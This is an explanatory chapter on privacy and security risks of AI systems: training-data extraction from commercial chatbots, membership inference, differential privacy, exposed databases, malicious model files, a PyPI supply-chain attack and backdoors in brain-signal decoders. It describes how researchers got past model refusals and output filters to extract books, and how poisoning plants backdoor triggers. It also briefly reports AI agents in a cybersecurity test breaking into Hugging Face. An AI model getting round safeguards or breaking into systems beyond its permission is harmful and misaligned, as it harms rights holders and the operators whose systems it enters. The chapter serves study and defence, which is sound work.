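*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the usual laboratory test, which gives a model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage of known training text and checks whether it produces the other 50. This test doesn't measure whether a model could reproduce a long document. In 2025, Cooper and colleagues showed that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from a short opening prompt. They had full control of the model, including how it chose each word.

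In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to extract books from four commercial models using only the access a customer has (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue the text exactly. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so a program sent them many versions of the instruction, with random changes to spelling and word order, until one worked. If the reply roughly matched the book, the program kept asking the model to continue, without supplying any more of the book's text.

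To score the result, the researchers divided the number of recovered words by the length of the book. They counted only words in the right order within nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. These are the results for the first Harry Potter book:

| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered instructions tried | 258 | 5,179 | None needed | None needed |
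| Share of book recovered | 95.8% | 4.0% | 76.8% | 70.3% |
| Longest passage, in words | 6,658 | 821 | 9,070 | 6,337 |
| Cost of continuing the text | $119.97 | $1.37 | $2.44 | $8.16 |

The settings differed between models, so the table is not a ranking. Claude also produced more than 94% of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. As a control, the team tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, after the training data cutoffs of all four models, and none of the models could continue it.

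Most of the other experiments recovered 10% of a book or less, even though the researchers had mainly picked books that Llama was known to have memorised. Unlike a patient's file, famous novels also appear on the web in many copies and quotations. The study shows that commercial models can memorise very long passages, but it provides little evidence of how often they memorise private documents.

### Filters and deduplication

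All four companies had safeguards against copying. Google's filter sometimes cut Gemini off in the middle of a book, but Ahmed and colleagues got past it by changing a setting and adding a few words to the request. Claude stopped refusing when they asked for shorter instalments. GPT-4.1 usually stopped after the first chapter, though it sometimes complied with a request it had refused earlier. The researchers told the affected companies in September 2025, and when they checked 90 days later, the procedure still worked on some systems.

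Customers can also weaken a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it. Liu and Mireshghallah (*Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, 2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full prose, as a writing assistant might. The models then reproduced up to 85–90% of copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning only on Haruki Murakami's novels led models to reproduce text by more than 30 unrelated authors. Models fine-tuned on synthetic text reproduced far less, which suggests that the fine-tuning reactivated passages memorised during pretraining.

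An output filter has another weakness with personal data. It can compare a model's answer with a list of copyrighted books, but a developer who had a complete list of the private facts in the training data could have removed them before training. Without such a list, the filter has to rely on the form of the text, and a private phone number looks the same as a restaurant's.

Deduplication removes repeated text, one cause of memorisation, before training. It made little difference for Pythia, whose developers released models trained with and without it. For the model with 6.9 billion parameters, Nasr and colleagues estimated that about 6.76 million 50-token sequences were extractable either way, and copied text made up slightly more of the deduplicated model's output. They blame the coarse method, which left repeated passages inside documents that differed elsewhere. A finer method should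 do better, but the model would still memorise some text from a single copy, and training for several epochs would repeat every document.

### When membership alone is private

Membership inference reveals less than extraction. The attacker already has a record, such as a copy of someone's blood test, and learns only whether the model was trained on it. If a model was trained only on patients with a disease that affects one person in 1,000, confirming that a neighbour's record was included raises the probability that he has the disease from 0.1% to 100%. If half the participants were healthy volunteers, the probability rises to 50%, which he may still not want an insurer to know.

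Comparing the model's loss on the record with an average, the simple method described earlier, works badly because some records are easy to predict whether or not the model has seen them. Shokri and colleagues, who introduced membership inference in 2017, dealt with this by training shadow models that imitate the target. The Likelihood Ratio Attack, or LiRA, develops the idea. The attacker trains many reference models, about half of them with the record and half without, and notes the loss each one gives it. This produces two ranges of losses, and the attacker checks which of them better fits the loss from the target model:

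Λ = p(loss | record included) / p(loss | record left out)

A large Λ means that the record was probably in the training data.

### Why false positives decide

An attack can be right more often than chance and still tell the attacker nothing useful about any particular person. What matters is how likely a flagged record is to be a true member. That depends on the true-positive rate (TPR, the share of members that the attack flags), the false-positive rate (FPR, the share of non-members it flags) and the prior π, the share of all the records under test that are members:

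P(member | flagged) = TPR·π / (TPR·π + FPR·(1 − π))

If 1,000 of 100,000 people were in the study, an attack with a TPR of 10% and an FPR of 0.1% flags 100 of the 1,000 members and 99 of the 99,000 others. About half of the people it flags are therefore members, compared with 1% of the whole group. An attack that flags 60% of members and 40% of non-members finds six times as many members, but it also flags 39,600 non-members, so only 1.5% of the people it flags were in the study.

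Average accuracy can hide a serious leak. An attack that identifies one patient in 1,000 with certainty and guesses about everyone else is right barely more than half the time, even though it exposes that patient. Researchers therefore judge membership inference attacks by how many members they identify at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%.

### Do these attacks work on language models?

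Researchers have disagreed for several years about how well attacks can tell whether a text was in a large language model's training data. Some papers reported an AUC of about 0.8. The AUC is the probability that an attack gives a random member of the training data a higher score than a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But these papers took their non-members from text written after the model's training data ended, so an attack could score well by detecting newer topics and vocabulary instead of membership. When other researchers drew members and non-members from the same source, the attacks often barely beat guessing.

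That left two possibilities. The attacks might have been too weak, since few researchers could afford to train sizeable reference models, or language models might resist membership inference. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) summarises the case for resistance: a large model is trained on a huge dataset for only a few passes, so each record has little effect on the model.

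In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested both explanations by running LiRA at a much larger scale. They trained over 4,000 models, with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, on random halves of a collection of web text. The attack clearly beat guessing, so weak methods explain some of the earlier failures. But with one epoch and about 20 tokens per parameter, which is typical of real training, the AUC never reached 0.7, with 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest.

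The attack worked better when training repeated the same data. It reached an AUC of 0.744 against a model trained twice on half the data, compared with 0.620 against one trained once on all of it. For another model, training for ten epochs raised the AUC from 0.573 to 0.797. This suggests that the risk is higher when an organisation trains repeatedly on a small private dataset than when a developer trains once on data from the web.

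LiRA was unreliable on individual records, even those it scored highest. Of the 1,000 highest-scoring records for one model, 713 were in the training data and 287 were not. Half of all the records in this test were in the training data, so a high score raised the odds from 1:1 to about 2.5:1. If only 1% had been, the same evidence would have raised the probability to 2.4%. Many of the classifications also depended on the random order of the training data.

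Hayes and colleagues then tried to extract the training records that LiRA had correctly identified as members. The easiest to extract had about a 1 in 100,000 chance of appearing in a single attempt. An attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of extracting it, found by solving 1 − (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ = 0.9 for n. So a record can be detectable as a member but hard to extract, and a developer who tests for one kind of leak cannot assume that the result covers the other.

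These models were small by commercial standards. Most of the tests used 128 reference models, and nobody outside a large company could train that many at the scale of a current chatbot. For now, the evidence favours the sceptics on single records in large web datasets. Some researchers now ask instead whether a whole dataset was used in training, because weak signals from thousands of records can add up to a clear answer. That would help a publisher more than someone looking for one patient's record.

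### A mathematical limit on what a model reveals

Differential privacy limits both kinds of leak through the training procedure itself. Let D be a dataset and D′ the same dataset with one record removed. Let M be the training procedure, which includes some randomness, and S any set of models it might produce. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets in either order and every S:

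Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

In words, including a record can make any outcome at most e^ε times as likely, apart from a tiny allowance, δ. If δ is zero, seeing the finished model can therefore raise an attacker's estimate of the odds that the record was included by a factor of at most e^ε. If ε = 1 and the attacker starts at 50%, the odds go from 1:1 to at most 2.72:1, which is a probability of 2.72/3.72, or 73%. This limit holds for any method of attack and anything else the attacker knows, as long as the 50% already reflects that knowledge.

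The definition also limits how well membership inference can work. If S is the set of models for which an attack flags the record, the inequality becomes TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ. The attack above, with a TPR of 10% and an FPR of 0.1%, is possible only if e^ε is at least 100, or ε is about 4.6. At the Census Bureau's ε of 19.61, e^ε is over 300 million, so the formula rules out very little, although a real attack may achieve far less than it allows.

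Developers usually achieve differential privacy by changing the training step. They calculate the adjustment each example would make to the parameters, shrink any adjustment larger than a fixed limit, add the adjustments together, and add random noise to the total. Because no example can contribute more than the limit, the noise can obscure whether any one example was present. Patterns shared by many examples survive because their contributions add up, whereas the noise largely cancels out. The model can still learn general facts, so differential privacy does not stop anyone from using the model to draw new conclusions about a person, for example from their brain recordings.

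### What the guarantee costs

In 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model trained from the start with differential privacy. Each training step combined about 518,000 examples, because larger batches reduce the effect of the added noise. The privacy guarantee has ε of at most 2 and a negligible δ. Under this guarantee, an attack that wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members can correctly identify at most about 0.74% of members. If 1% of the tested records were members, a flagged record would have at most a 7% chance of being one.

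*VaultGemma* (2025), the technical report, states that these figures apply to sequences of 1,024 tokens, not to people or whole documents. Some documents could enter the training data up to seven times, and each copy counts separately. The general rule multiplies ε by the number of copies, so seven copies could raise ε to 14 and e^ε to about 1.2 million. A fact that appears on many different web pages has just as little protection.

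In the standard test, Google gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples and found no case in which it reproduced the next 50, even approximately. Every earlier Gemma model had memorised a detectable amount. The test shows only how the model responds to ordinary prompts, which was also the weakness of such tests on ChatGPT, but here a mathematical guarantee supports the result.

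The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a model of the same size without differential privacy, and GPT-2, from 2019. The first four rows come from Google's report and give the percentage of correct answers. The last two come from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) and give the average share of claims in each model's answers that were factually supported.

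| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing the likely next event (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Social situations (SIQA) | 46.2% | 49.3% | Not given |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| Supported claims about AI | 43.2% | 51.9% | 27.7% |
| Supported claims about science | 39.5% | 50.4% | 39.1% |

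Google says VaultGemma performs about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. Some of the gap may have other causes, since VaultGemma uses the data and most of the design of the older Gemma 2. The largest loss is in general knowledge. This makes sense because the training procedure limits the influence of each document, which makes a fact that appears in only a few documents hard to learn, whether or not it is private.

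A common alternative is to train normally on web text and apply differential privacy only when fine-tuning on sensitive records. A hospital could protect its patients' files this way while starting from a more capable model. Google's report warns that calling such a model private can give a false sense of security, because it can still leak anything it memorised from the web before fine-tuning.

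## Exposed databases and malicious model files

Differential privacy limits what a model reveals about its training data, but it doesn't protect people's conversations with the finished model, which companies often log in ordinary databases. In January 2025, the cloud security company Wiz found that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had left such a database open to the internet without a password. It held users' chats in plain text, so anyone could read them without attacking a model.

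### How Wiz found DeepSeek's database

Soon after DeepSeek attracted worldwide attention with R1, a model that rivalled OpenAI's o1, Wiz checked how well the company had secured its public systems. The researchers first found about 30 public addresses under DeepSeek's domain name. Most looked harmless, such as the chatbot, a status page and documentation for programmers. They then looked for open ports, the numbered entry points that a computer uses for different kinds of traffic. Websites normally need only two, but Wiz found two others open. Both led to ClickHouse, an open-source database that many companies use for logs.

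The database had a web page for typing in queries, so the researchers could list its tables from a browser. One table contained over a million log entries, the earliest from 6 January 2025. The entries included chat histories, details of DeepSeek's internal systems, and API keys, which are the secret codes that programs use to identify themselves to a service. Wiz said on its blog that the search had taken minutes (Fortune, 2025).

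Wiz reports that anyone could read the logs and take full control of the database's operations. Depending on its settings, the database might also have exposed passwords and files from the server. The researchers did not try this, because they limited themselves to finding out what was there. They also did not count the people affected. A million log entries could represent far fewer conversations, since one message can produce several entries.

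DeepSeek closed the database promptly after Wiz reported it, though Wiz does not say exactly how quickly. Wiz published its findings on 29 January, so the logs covered at most 23 days. The database may not have become public when the logs began, because DeepSeek could have opened it later, or opened it earlier and deleted older entries. Wiz also does not say whether anyone else had got in first. Its methods were routine, so a criminal could have found the database just as easily, but only DeepSeek's connection records could show whether one did.

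The exposed database would have been much more useful to a thief than extracted training data, because the thief could have searched the chats for a particular person's name. The flaw was also much easier to fix, since DeepSeek could close the database completely without retraining anything. Closing it would not recover any copies already made, however. A BCI manufacturer that made the same mistake would expose whatever brain recordings its app had uploaded.

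### Model files that run code

To share a model, a developer saves its parameters in a file, and the recipient's computer loads them into memory. Many programs written in Python, the main language of AI development, have done this with a module called pickle. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that pickle saves an object as a small program for rebuilding it. Python runs that program whenever someone loads the file.

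In a harmless model file, the instructions create arrays of numbers and put them in the right layers. But pickle instructions can also call other Python functions, including ones that run commands on the computer. An attacker can insert such a call before the instructions that build the model. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) shows an example in which a few extra instructions at the start of a model file delete the developer's files as it loads. The code runs even if the victim never uses the model, and it runs with the victim's permissions, so it can usually read their documents and saved keys.

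This is different from a backdoor planted through poisoned training data, which can sit in a file that contains only numbers and loads safely.

| | Malicious code in the file | Backdoor in the parameters |
|---|---|---|
| When it acts | As soon as someone loads the file | When an input contains the trigger |
| What it controls | The computer that loads the file | The model's output |
| Where a defender can look | The instructions in the file | The parameters and the model's behaviour |
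| Effect of a numbers-only format | Removes the instructions | None |

A backdoor like the one Hu and colleagues planted can also give an attacker control of the computer if the model is an agent that can run commands.

### Why a scanner missed two files

Hugging Face is the largest public repository of trained models. In January 2025, the security company ReversingLabs found two models there that contained malicious code. Loading either model would open a reverse shell, which connects the victim's computer to the attacker's server and lets the attacker issue commands. Hugging Face checks uploads with a tool called Picklescan, which had not marked either model as unsafe.

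One probable reason was that the files were compressed in the 7z format. PyTorch, a widely used AI library, normally uses ZIP for its pickle files. The files' instructions also became invalid shortly after the malicious code, and Picklescan could not properly scan damaged files.

ReversingLabs tested this second weakness with a harmless pickle file that wrote text to disk. Picklescan correctly gave a warning. The researchers then inserted one stray byte just before the end of the file, and Picklescan reported an error but no dangerous function. Python executes each instruction as it reads the file, so it still wrote the text before failing at the stray byte.

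ReversingLabs reported the models on 20 January. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours and changed Picklescan to detect threats in broken files. The researchers thought the models looked like a trial of the technique. Neither imitated a popular model, and PyTorch's standard loading function could not open them because of their unusual compression. Their presence on a public service is weak evidence that anyone was harmed.

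Other uploads look more like ordinary crime. Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned* describes PyTorch files on Hugging Face that downloaded and ran remote access trojans, which let an attacker control a computer remotely. One of them contacted a server that its operator had hidden behind a commercial network service.

Picklescan's more basic limitation was that it compared the functions in a file with a list of dangerous ones, so an attacker could look for a harmful function missing from the list. The security company Checkmarx had already found some such functions. JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) described three other critical ways to bypass the scanner. One got around the list, and another used deliberate errors in a ZIP archive. According to The Hacker News (2025), JFrog disclosed these flaws privately on 29 June 2025, and a fixed version followed on 9 September. During those 72 days, a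 clean scan could have falsely reassured users.

### What safetensors does and does not prevent

File formats that cannot contain instructions are safer. Hugging Face's safetensors format stores only the model's numbers and descriptive text, called metadata, so there is no embedded program to run when the file is loaded. PyTorch now loads only a model's parameters by default, even from the older format.

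However, a model also needs software to arrange the numbers, and that software can have flaws. Unit 42 found the same mistake in three libraries, from NVIDIA, Salesforce, and a collaboration between Apple and the Swiss university EPFL. Each library read the name of a component from a model's metadata and passed it to a tool called Hydra. Hydra was supposed to build that component, but it would call any Python function whose name it received. An attacker could therefore put the name of a function that runs code in the metadata, and the library would call it.

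Two of these libraries worked only with safetensors. Salesforce's read the metadata from a separate settings file, while the Apple and EPFL library could also read it from inside the safetensors file. The file stored this metadata as text, but the library treated it as code. NVIDIA's NeMo library used its own format and had apparently contained the flaw since at least 2020.

Unit 42 notified the developers in April 2025, and all of them have since fixed their libraries. By December 2025, it had found no malicious files that used the flaws. It had also counted more than 100 Python libraries supporting models on Hugging Face, almost 50 of which used Hydra in some way. Most of those may be safe, but a user can't tell by checking only the file format.

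Lists of forbidden functions work poorly because Python code can often reach the same function by several names. Hydra's developers added such a list as a repair, and Unit 42 found it easy to evade. NVIDIA instead made a list of permitted components. Its library looks up each name, checks what it refers to, and rejects anything unexpected.

PyTorch's stricter loading mode has had a flaw too. *New Vulnerabilities in NVIDIA NeMo and Meta PyTorch Enable Full System Compromise* (Cherny, 2026) reports a way to bypass it by exploiting how PyTorch handles memory, along with another flaw in NeMo. A memory bug like this takes more skill to exploit than a pickle file, which runs code by design, and PyTorch's developers can patch it.

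Old pickle files also remain a problem. *PickleBall* (2025) found that pickle models were still common among Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month, and that their monthly downloads were rising. Developers who convert a model to safetensors often leave the pickle version beside it for older software.

No file format protects a user who runs a stranger's program. On 7 May 2026, the security company HiddenLayer found a Hugging Face repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the attacker instructed users to start a script, so the attack did not need a malicious model file. The script first printed fake training output. On Windows, it then downloaded a program that stole browser passwords, login cookies and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets.

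The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers that number almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names in one of two patterns typical of automatic generation. This was a working criminal operation that shared a server with another malware campaign, but the number of people who ran the script is unknown.

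### LiteLLM and the tool that was meant to protect it

Attackers can also reach many AI applications at once by compromising a component that the applications share. LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program send requests to models from many companies. It often holds the keys for those companies' services, and other AI tools install it automatically. On 24 March 2026, someone uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public source of Python packages.

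LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) confirms the compromise. The added code searched for passwords, cloud credentials and other keys, encrypted them, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. The attacker had uploaded the packages directly to PyPI and left the public source code unchanged, so reviewing that code would not have revealed the attack.

LiteLLM believes the theft began with Trivy, a tool its developers used to scan their software for security problems. Dholakia and Jaff, who run the company, say in *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) that its automated build system always fetched the newest version of Trivy and ran every step in one shared environment. That environment also contained the long-lasting keys for publishing new releases, so a compromised version of Trivy could read the keys, and the attackers could use them to publish as LiteLLM. Datadog's *LiteLLM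 and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the wider campaign to an attack on Trivy five days earlier. The campaign spread to telnyx, another Python package, on 27 March.

The accounts disagree about how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine and counts more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure is more believable. People normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute across all versions, but 119,000 downloads in 40 minutes would be almost 3,000 a minute. Over 152 minutes, they come to about 780 a minute, or 46% of the usual rate, which fits PyPI's estimate that 40% to 50% of installations take the latest version.

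The number of downloads can exceed the number of victims, since one organisation's automated systems may install a package many times. LiteLLM says that customers who used its official container image, a ready-made installation with fixed versions of its components, were not affected. PyPI recommends that other developers also fix their versions by recording the exact version and cryptographic fingerprint of each package, so that a new release is not installed without their knowledge. Developers can also set their tools to ignore anything published in the last three days. This would have blocked both malicious LiteLLM versions, but it also delays urgent security fixes, so developers need a way to let those through.

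In July 2026, AI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, as OpenAI confirms in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruders reached some internal datasets and credentials, but the company found no sign of tampering with its public models.

### Do ordinary failures cause more breaches?

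Wiz concluded from the DeepSeek case that the immediate dangers to AI services come from the infrastructure around the models. The public cases support this. The criminals behind the fake Privacy Filter and the LiteLLM packages used conventional malware, while the private data that leaked from ChatGPT through hidden instructions went to researchers. It makes sense for a company to secure its databases and software before it worries about membership inference. But nobody has a reliable count of each kind of breach, and the available collections are poor substitutes.

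*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) assembled one of the largest incident datasets, with 7,714 entries. The study could classify 6,639 of them. Of those, 6,297 (95%) came from public databases of software flaws, and the other 342 came from a collection of AI-related harms and controversies. The 95% mostly reflects where the researchers looked, so it doesn't measure the share of breaches caused by ordinary software.

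*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) distinguishes flaw databases, which describe potential weaknesses, from incident databases, which describe what happened and who was affected. NVIDIA's metadata flaw has an entry in a flaw database, CVE-2025-23304, even though Unit 42 found no attack that used it. DeepSeek's open database exposed real conversations, but a mistake in one company's settings would not normally receive a CVE number.

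Incident databases include much that has nothing to do with hacking. By March 2026, the AI Incident Database, which volunteers help compile, contained 5,499 reports about 1,366 incidents. It accepts alleged harms and near misses, and *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* notes that its subjects include discrimination and misinformation. Incident databases also miss events that no journalist or researcher notices, and *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), which uses incidents of this kind, names reporting bias as a limitation.

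Exposed databases and malicious packages can be much easier to notice than attacks on models. An outsider can find an open database by searching the internet, and a security company has a commercial reason to publish the discovery. A malicious package leaves a file that investigators can examine. Even so, Trend Micro attributes the discovery of the LiteLLM malware to a bug that made it start endless copies of itself and crash the computer. FutureSearch reports in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that it was the first to alert PyPI, more than an hour after the upload by PyPI's timeline. Without the bug, the malware might have gone unnoticed for longer. An attack on a model can look like a customer's normal questions or, like ShadowLeak, leave the victim no trace.

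This could greatly distort the comparison. Suppose that ordinary software failures and attacks on models each caused 100 breaches, and that half of the first group became public but only 5% of the second. The public record would show 50 ordinary failures and five attacks on models, a ratio of ten to one. The actual detection rates are unknown, so the record isn't enough to determine how much of the difference is real.

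## Attacks on the models that decode brain signals

The decoder in a brain-computer interface is a trained model, so an attacker can poison its training data or alter its input, as with a language model or a sign classifier. The device could then type a letter the user did not choose or turn a wheelchair the wrong way. In *EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces Are Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2020) planted a backdoor in EEG decoders and used a faint electrical pulse to trigger it. In the most successful cases, the pulse forced the attacker's chosen answer more than 95% of the time, and without it the decoder worked about as well as before. However, the researchers added the pulse to stored recordings, not to the signals of someone using a device, and most later studies have the same limitation.

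### How a speller finds a letter

A speller lets people type without moving. One common kind shows a grid of letters and flashes the rows and columns in random order while the user concentrates on one letter. A person's brain produces a rise in voltage, called the P300 response, roughly 200 to 500 milliseconds after a rare event they are waiting for, as Dolan explains in *Scientists created a Doctor Octopus-inspired brain interface for controlling robotic arms*. The row and column that contain the user's letter should trigger the strongest response, so the speller picks the letter where they cross.

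The decoder receives one short recording, or trial, after each flash. In a dataset that several of these studies use, a trial lasts one second and comes from 32 electrodes, each measured 128 times a second. The input x is therefore a table of 32 × 128 = 4,096 numbers, with a row for each electrode (or channel) and a column for each moment. The output f_θ(x) is a score for how much the trial resembles a P300 response. One score is unreliable because the response is small compared with the brain's other activity, so the speller flashes each row several times and adds up the scores:

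chosen row = arg max_r Σ_k f_θ(x_{r,k})

Here x_{r,k} is the trial after the k-th flash of row r. The speller chooses the column in the same way. Averaging 16 flashes reduces random noise to about a quarter of its original size relative to the response.

Another kind of speller makes each letter flicker at a different frequency and looks for those frequencies in the user's brain activity. Motor-imagery decoders detect which part of the body the user imagines moving, and can be used, for example, to steer a wheelchair.

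All of these decoders must handle large differences between people's brain signals. Calibrating a decoder for each new user is slow and tiring, but developers can shorten or skip it with transfer learning, which reuses recordings of other people. *Active Poisoning* (Jiang, Meng et al., 2024) points out that an attacker could offer such recordings for download.

### A pulse that forces the answer

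Meng and colleagues assume that the attacker can add a small number of poisoned recordings to the training data. The attacker might work on the project, or might publish a dataset and wait for developers to use it. Many sites require people to register before downloading EEG data, which would let the attacker identify the victims. A developer is unlikely to notice the poisoned recordings by looking at them, because few people inspect raw EEG and it is hard to tell a valid signal from an invalid one.

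The trigger is a narrow periodic pulse, which resembles common electrical interference. It has a height a, a period T and a duty cycle d, the fraction of each period for which it is on:

pulse(t) = a during the first d·T seconds of each period, and 0 for the rest

In the main experiments, the period T was 0.2 seconds and the duty cycle d was 10%, so the pulse came on five times a second for 20 milliseconds each time. The attacker adds the pulse to some training trials and gives them all the same label, such as "this is the letter the user wants". The decoder learns to associate the pulse with that label, just as the poisoned language models learned to associate a made-up word with gibberish. The attacker can later add the pulse to a live signal to make the decoder output that label.

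The team tested this on three public datasets:

- The error-detection dataset contains 340 trials from each of 16 people who had just seen a speller's guess. The decoder judges from their reaction whether the guess was right, and the attacker wants it always to answer "right".
- The imagined-movement dataset contains 160 trials from each of 14 people who imagined moving either their right hand or both feet. The attacker's answer is "both feet".
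- The P300 dataset contains about 3,300 trials from each of eight people, four of them disabled, who watched six flashing images. The attacker's answer is that the user was waiting for the image that has just flashed.

In each run, the researchers made the poisoned trials from one person's recordings and tested the decoder on another person's. They trained the decoder on everyone else's recordings plus the poisoned trials, which numbered about 10% of the clean ones. They repeated this 70 to 150 times per dataset. They tried two neural networks, EEGNet and the larger DeepCNN, and a traditional decoder that learns from the training data how much weight to give each channel and applies a linear classifier. The table gives results for the middle of three pulse strengths. The last two columns show how often the pulse produced the attacker's answer in trials where a different answer was correct.

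| Task and decoder | Accuracy after clean training | Accuracy after poisoning | Pulse works after clean training | Pulse works after poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error detection, EEGNet | 65.5% | 65.5% | 5.2% | 76.8% |
| Error detection, traditional | 64.8% | 66.5% | 6.0% | 87.1% |
| Imagined movement, EEGNet | 63.0% | 61.7% | 2.3% | 56.3% |
| Imagined movement, traditional | 54.2% | 50.4% | 0.8% | 20.3% |
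| P300, EEGNet | 66.7% | 66.4% | 0.7% | 97.6% |
| P300, traditional | 63.8% | 60.2% | 6.6% | 99.0% |

A stronger pulse raised EEGNet's figure on imagined movement from 56.3% to 86.6%. The traditional decoder for that task was barely better than chance even before the poisoning, so its apparent resistance may only mean that it learned as little about the pulse as it did about the brain signal.

The attack was sometimes easier to detect than the table suggests. With the weakest pulse in the P300 task, accuracy on clean trials fell from 66.7% to 56.3% for EEGNet and from 63.8% to 48.0% for the traditional decoder, which a developer would probably notice. Perhaps the pulse was too faint for the decoders to learn to distinguish poisoned trials from ordinary ones, so the false labels also reduced their accuracy on clean trials.

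Smaller amounts of poison also worked against EEGNet. In the P300 task, a 1% dose (about 58 trials) gave an average success rate of 80%. The other two tasks needed 6%, or 100 to 130 trials, to reach 60%.

### Four obstacles to attacking a live signal

Earlier attacks on EEG decoders were evasion attacks, which alter only the input. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing* (2021), Wu, Xu and colleagues trace them to a 2019 experiment by Zhang and Wu, who inserted a "jamming module" between the signal-cleaning software and the decoder. The module greatly reduced the accuracy of three neural networks with changes too small to see. But the method assumed that the attacker had a complete recording of the trial and time to analyze it. Wu, Xu and colleagues list four obstacles to using it on a signal that is still coming in.

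A perturbation may work only on the trial it was calculated for, and because brain activity never repeats exactly, the attacker would have to calculate a new one after every flash. Each electrode may also need its own waveform. The calculation may require the signal from the whole trial, because the gradient depends on all of it, and by the time the trial ends, it is too late to alter the beginning. Finally, the perturbation may need exact timing. At 128 measurements a second, a delay of a tenth of a second shifts it by about 13 columns of the input table.

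*Tiny noise, big mistakes* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack on spellers that overcame two of these obstacles. The researchers had full knowledge of the speller's decoder and used its training data to compute a fixed noise template for the result they wanted. Because they prepared the template in advance, they did not need to see the user's signal first or recalculate the noise for each trial. They reported that the noise was tiny but could make the speller output any character the attacker chose. For example, it could change "Y" to "N" and reverse a patient's answer to a yes-or-no question. An EEG speller may be the only way to communicate for some people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that gradually paralyses the body.

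The template still contained a different waveform for each channel, and it worked best when the attacker knew when a trial would begin. Timing matters because a speller's decoder picks the letter whose row and column flashes are followed by the strongest response. To type a particular letter, the attacker has to time the noise to follow those flashes, since noise after the wrong flash supports the wrong letter.

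| Obstacle | 2019 evasion attack | 2021 speller attack | Pulse backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied to one trial | Remains | Overcome | Overcome |
| Tied to particular channels | Remains | Remains | Overcome |
| Needs the signal before it arrives | Remains | Overcome | Overcome |
| Needs exact timing | Remains | Remains | Overcome |

The pulse overcomes all four because the attacker chooses it before the decoder exists and trains the decoder to respond to it. The same pulse works for every trial and channel. Meng and colleagues shifted the pulse by a random amount in each poisoned trial so that an attacker would not have to time it, and the resulting backdoors worked wherever in the trial the pulse began.

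Many systems subtract the average of all channels from each one, which removes a pulse that is the same on every channel. If the attacker adds a pulse of height a to only m of the C channels, the subtraction leaves a(1 − m/C) on those channels, or 90% of the pulse when m is a tenth of C. Meng and colleagues therefore tried random subsets of channels. Using 30% of the channels raised the success rate from 75.5% to 95.6% for EEGNet in the error-detection task, but using 10% lowered it from 98.7% to 57.3% for DeepCNN in the P300 task.

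In their review, Wu and colleagues called the pulse the most practical attack on BCIs to date. Dongrui Wu, the review's first author, was also the senior author of the pulse study, and his group at Huazhong University of Science and Technology did much of the other research the review covers. The rating also doesn't account for a fifth obstacle that the pulse introduces, which is getting poisoned recordings into the training data.

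Spellers with flickering letters are vulnerable to a simpler attack that needs no poisoning. Bian and colleagues added a square wave, a signal that switches regularly between two values, at the flicker frequency of the letter they wanted. The speller then chose that letter almost every time, whatever the user was looking at. The decoders in this test only compare frequencies, so they had no training data.

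Each of these attacks still requires a way to alter the signal. Other researchers have intercepted and changed the data that a consumer headset sends over Bluetooth. In *Brain-Hack*, Armengol-Urpi, Kovacs and Sarma consider access to the data stream the main practical difficulty with earlier attacks and propose injecting false brain waves by radio instead.

### Backdoors in filters and shared recordings

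Two papers that Wu's group posted in December 2024 describe attacks on other parts of the system. *Adversarial Filtering Based Evasion and Backdoor Attacks to EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Meng, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) covers attacks on the signal processing before the decoder. EEG software routinely mixes channels to bring out the useful part of the signal, and an attacker can hide a malicious mixture among these steps.

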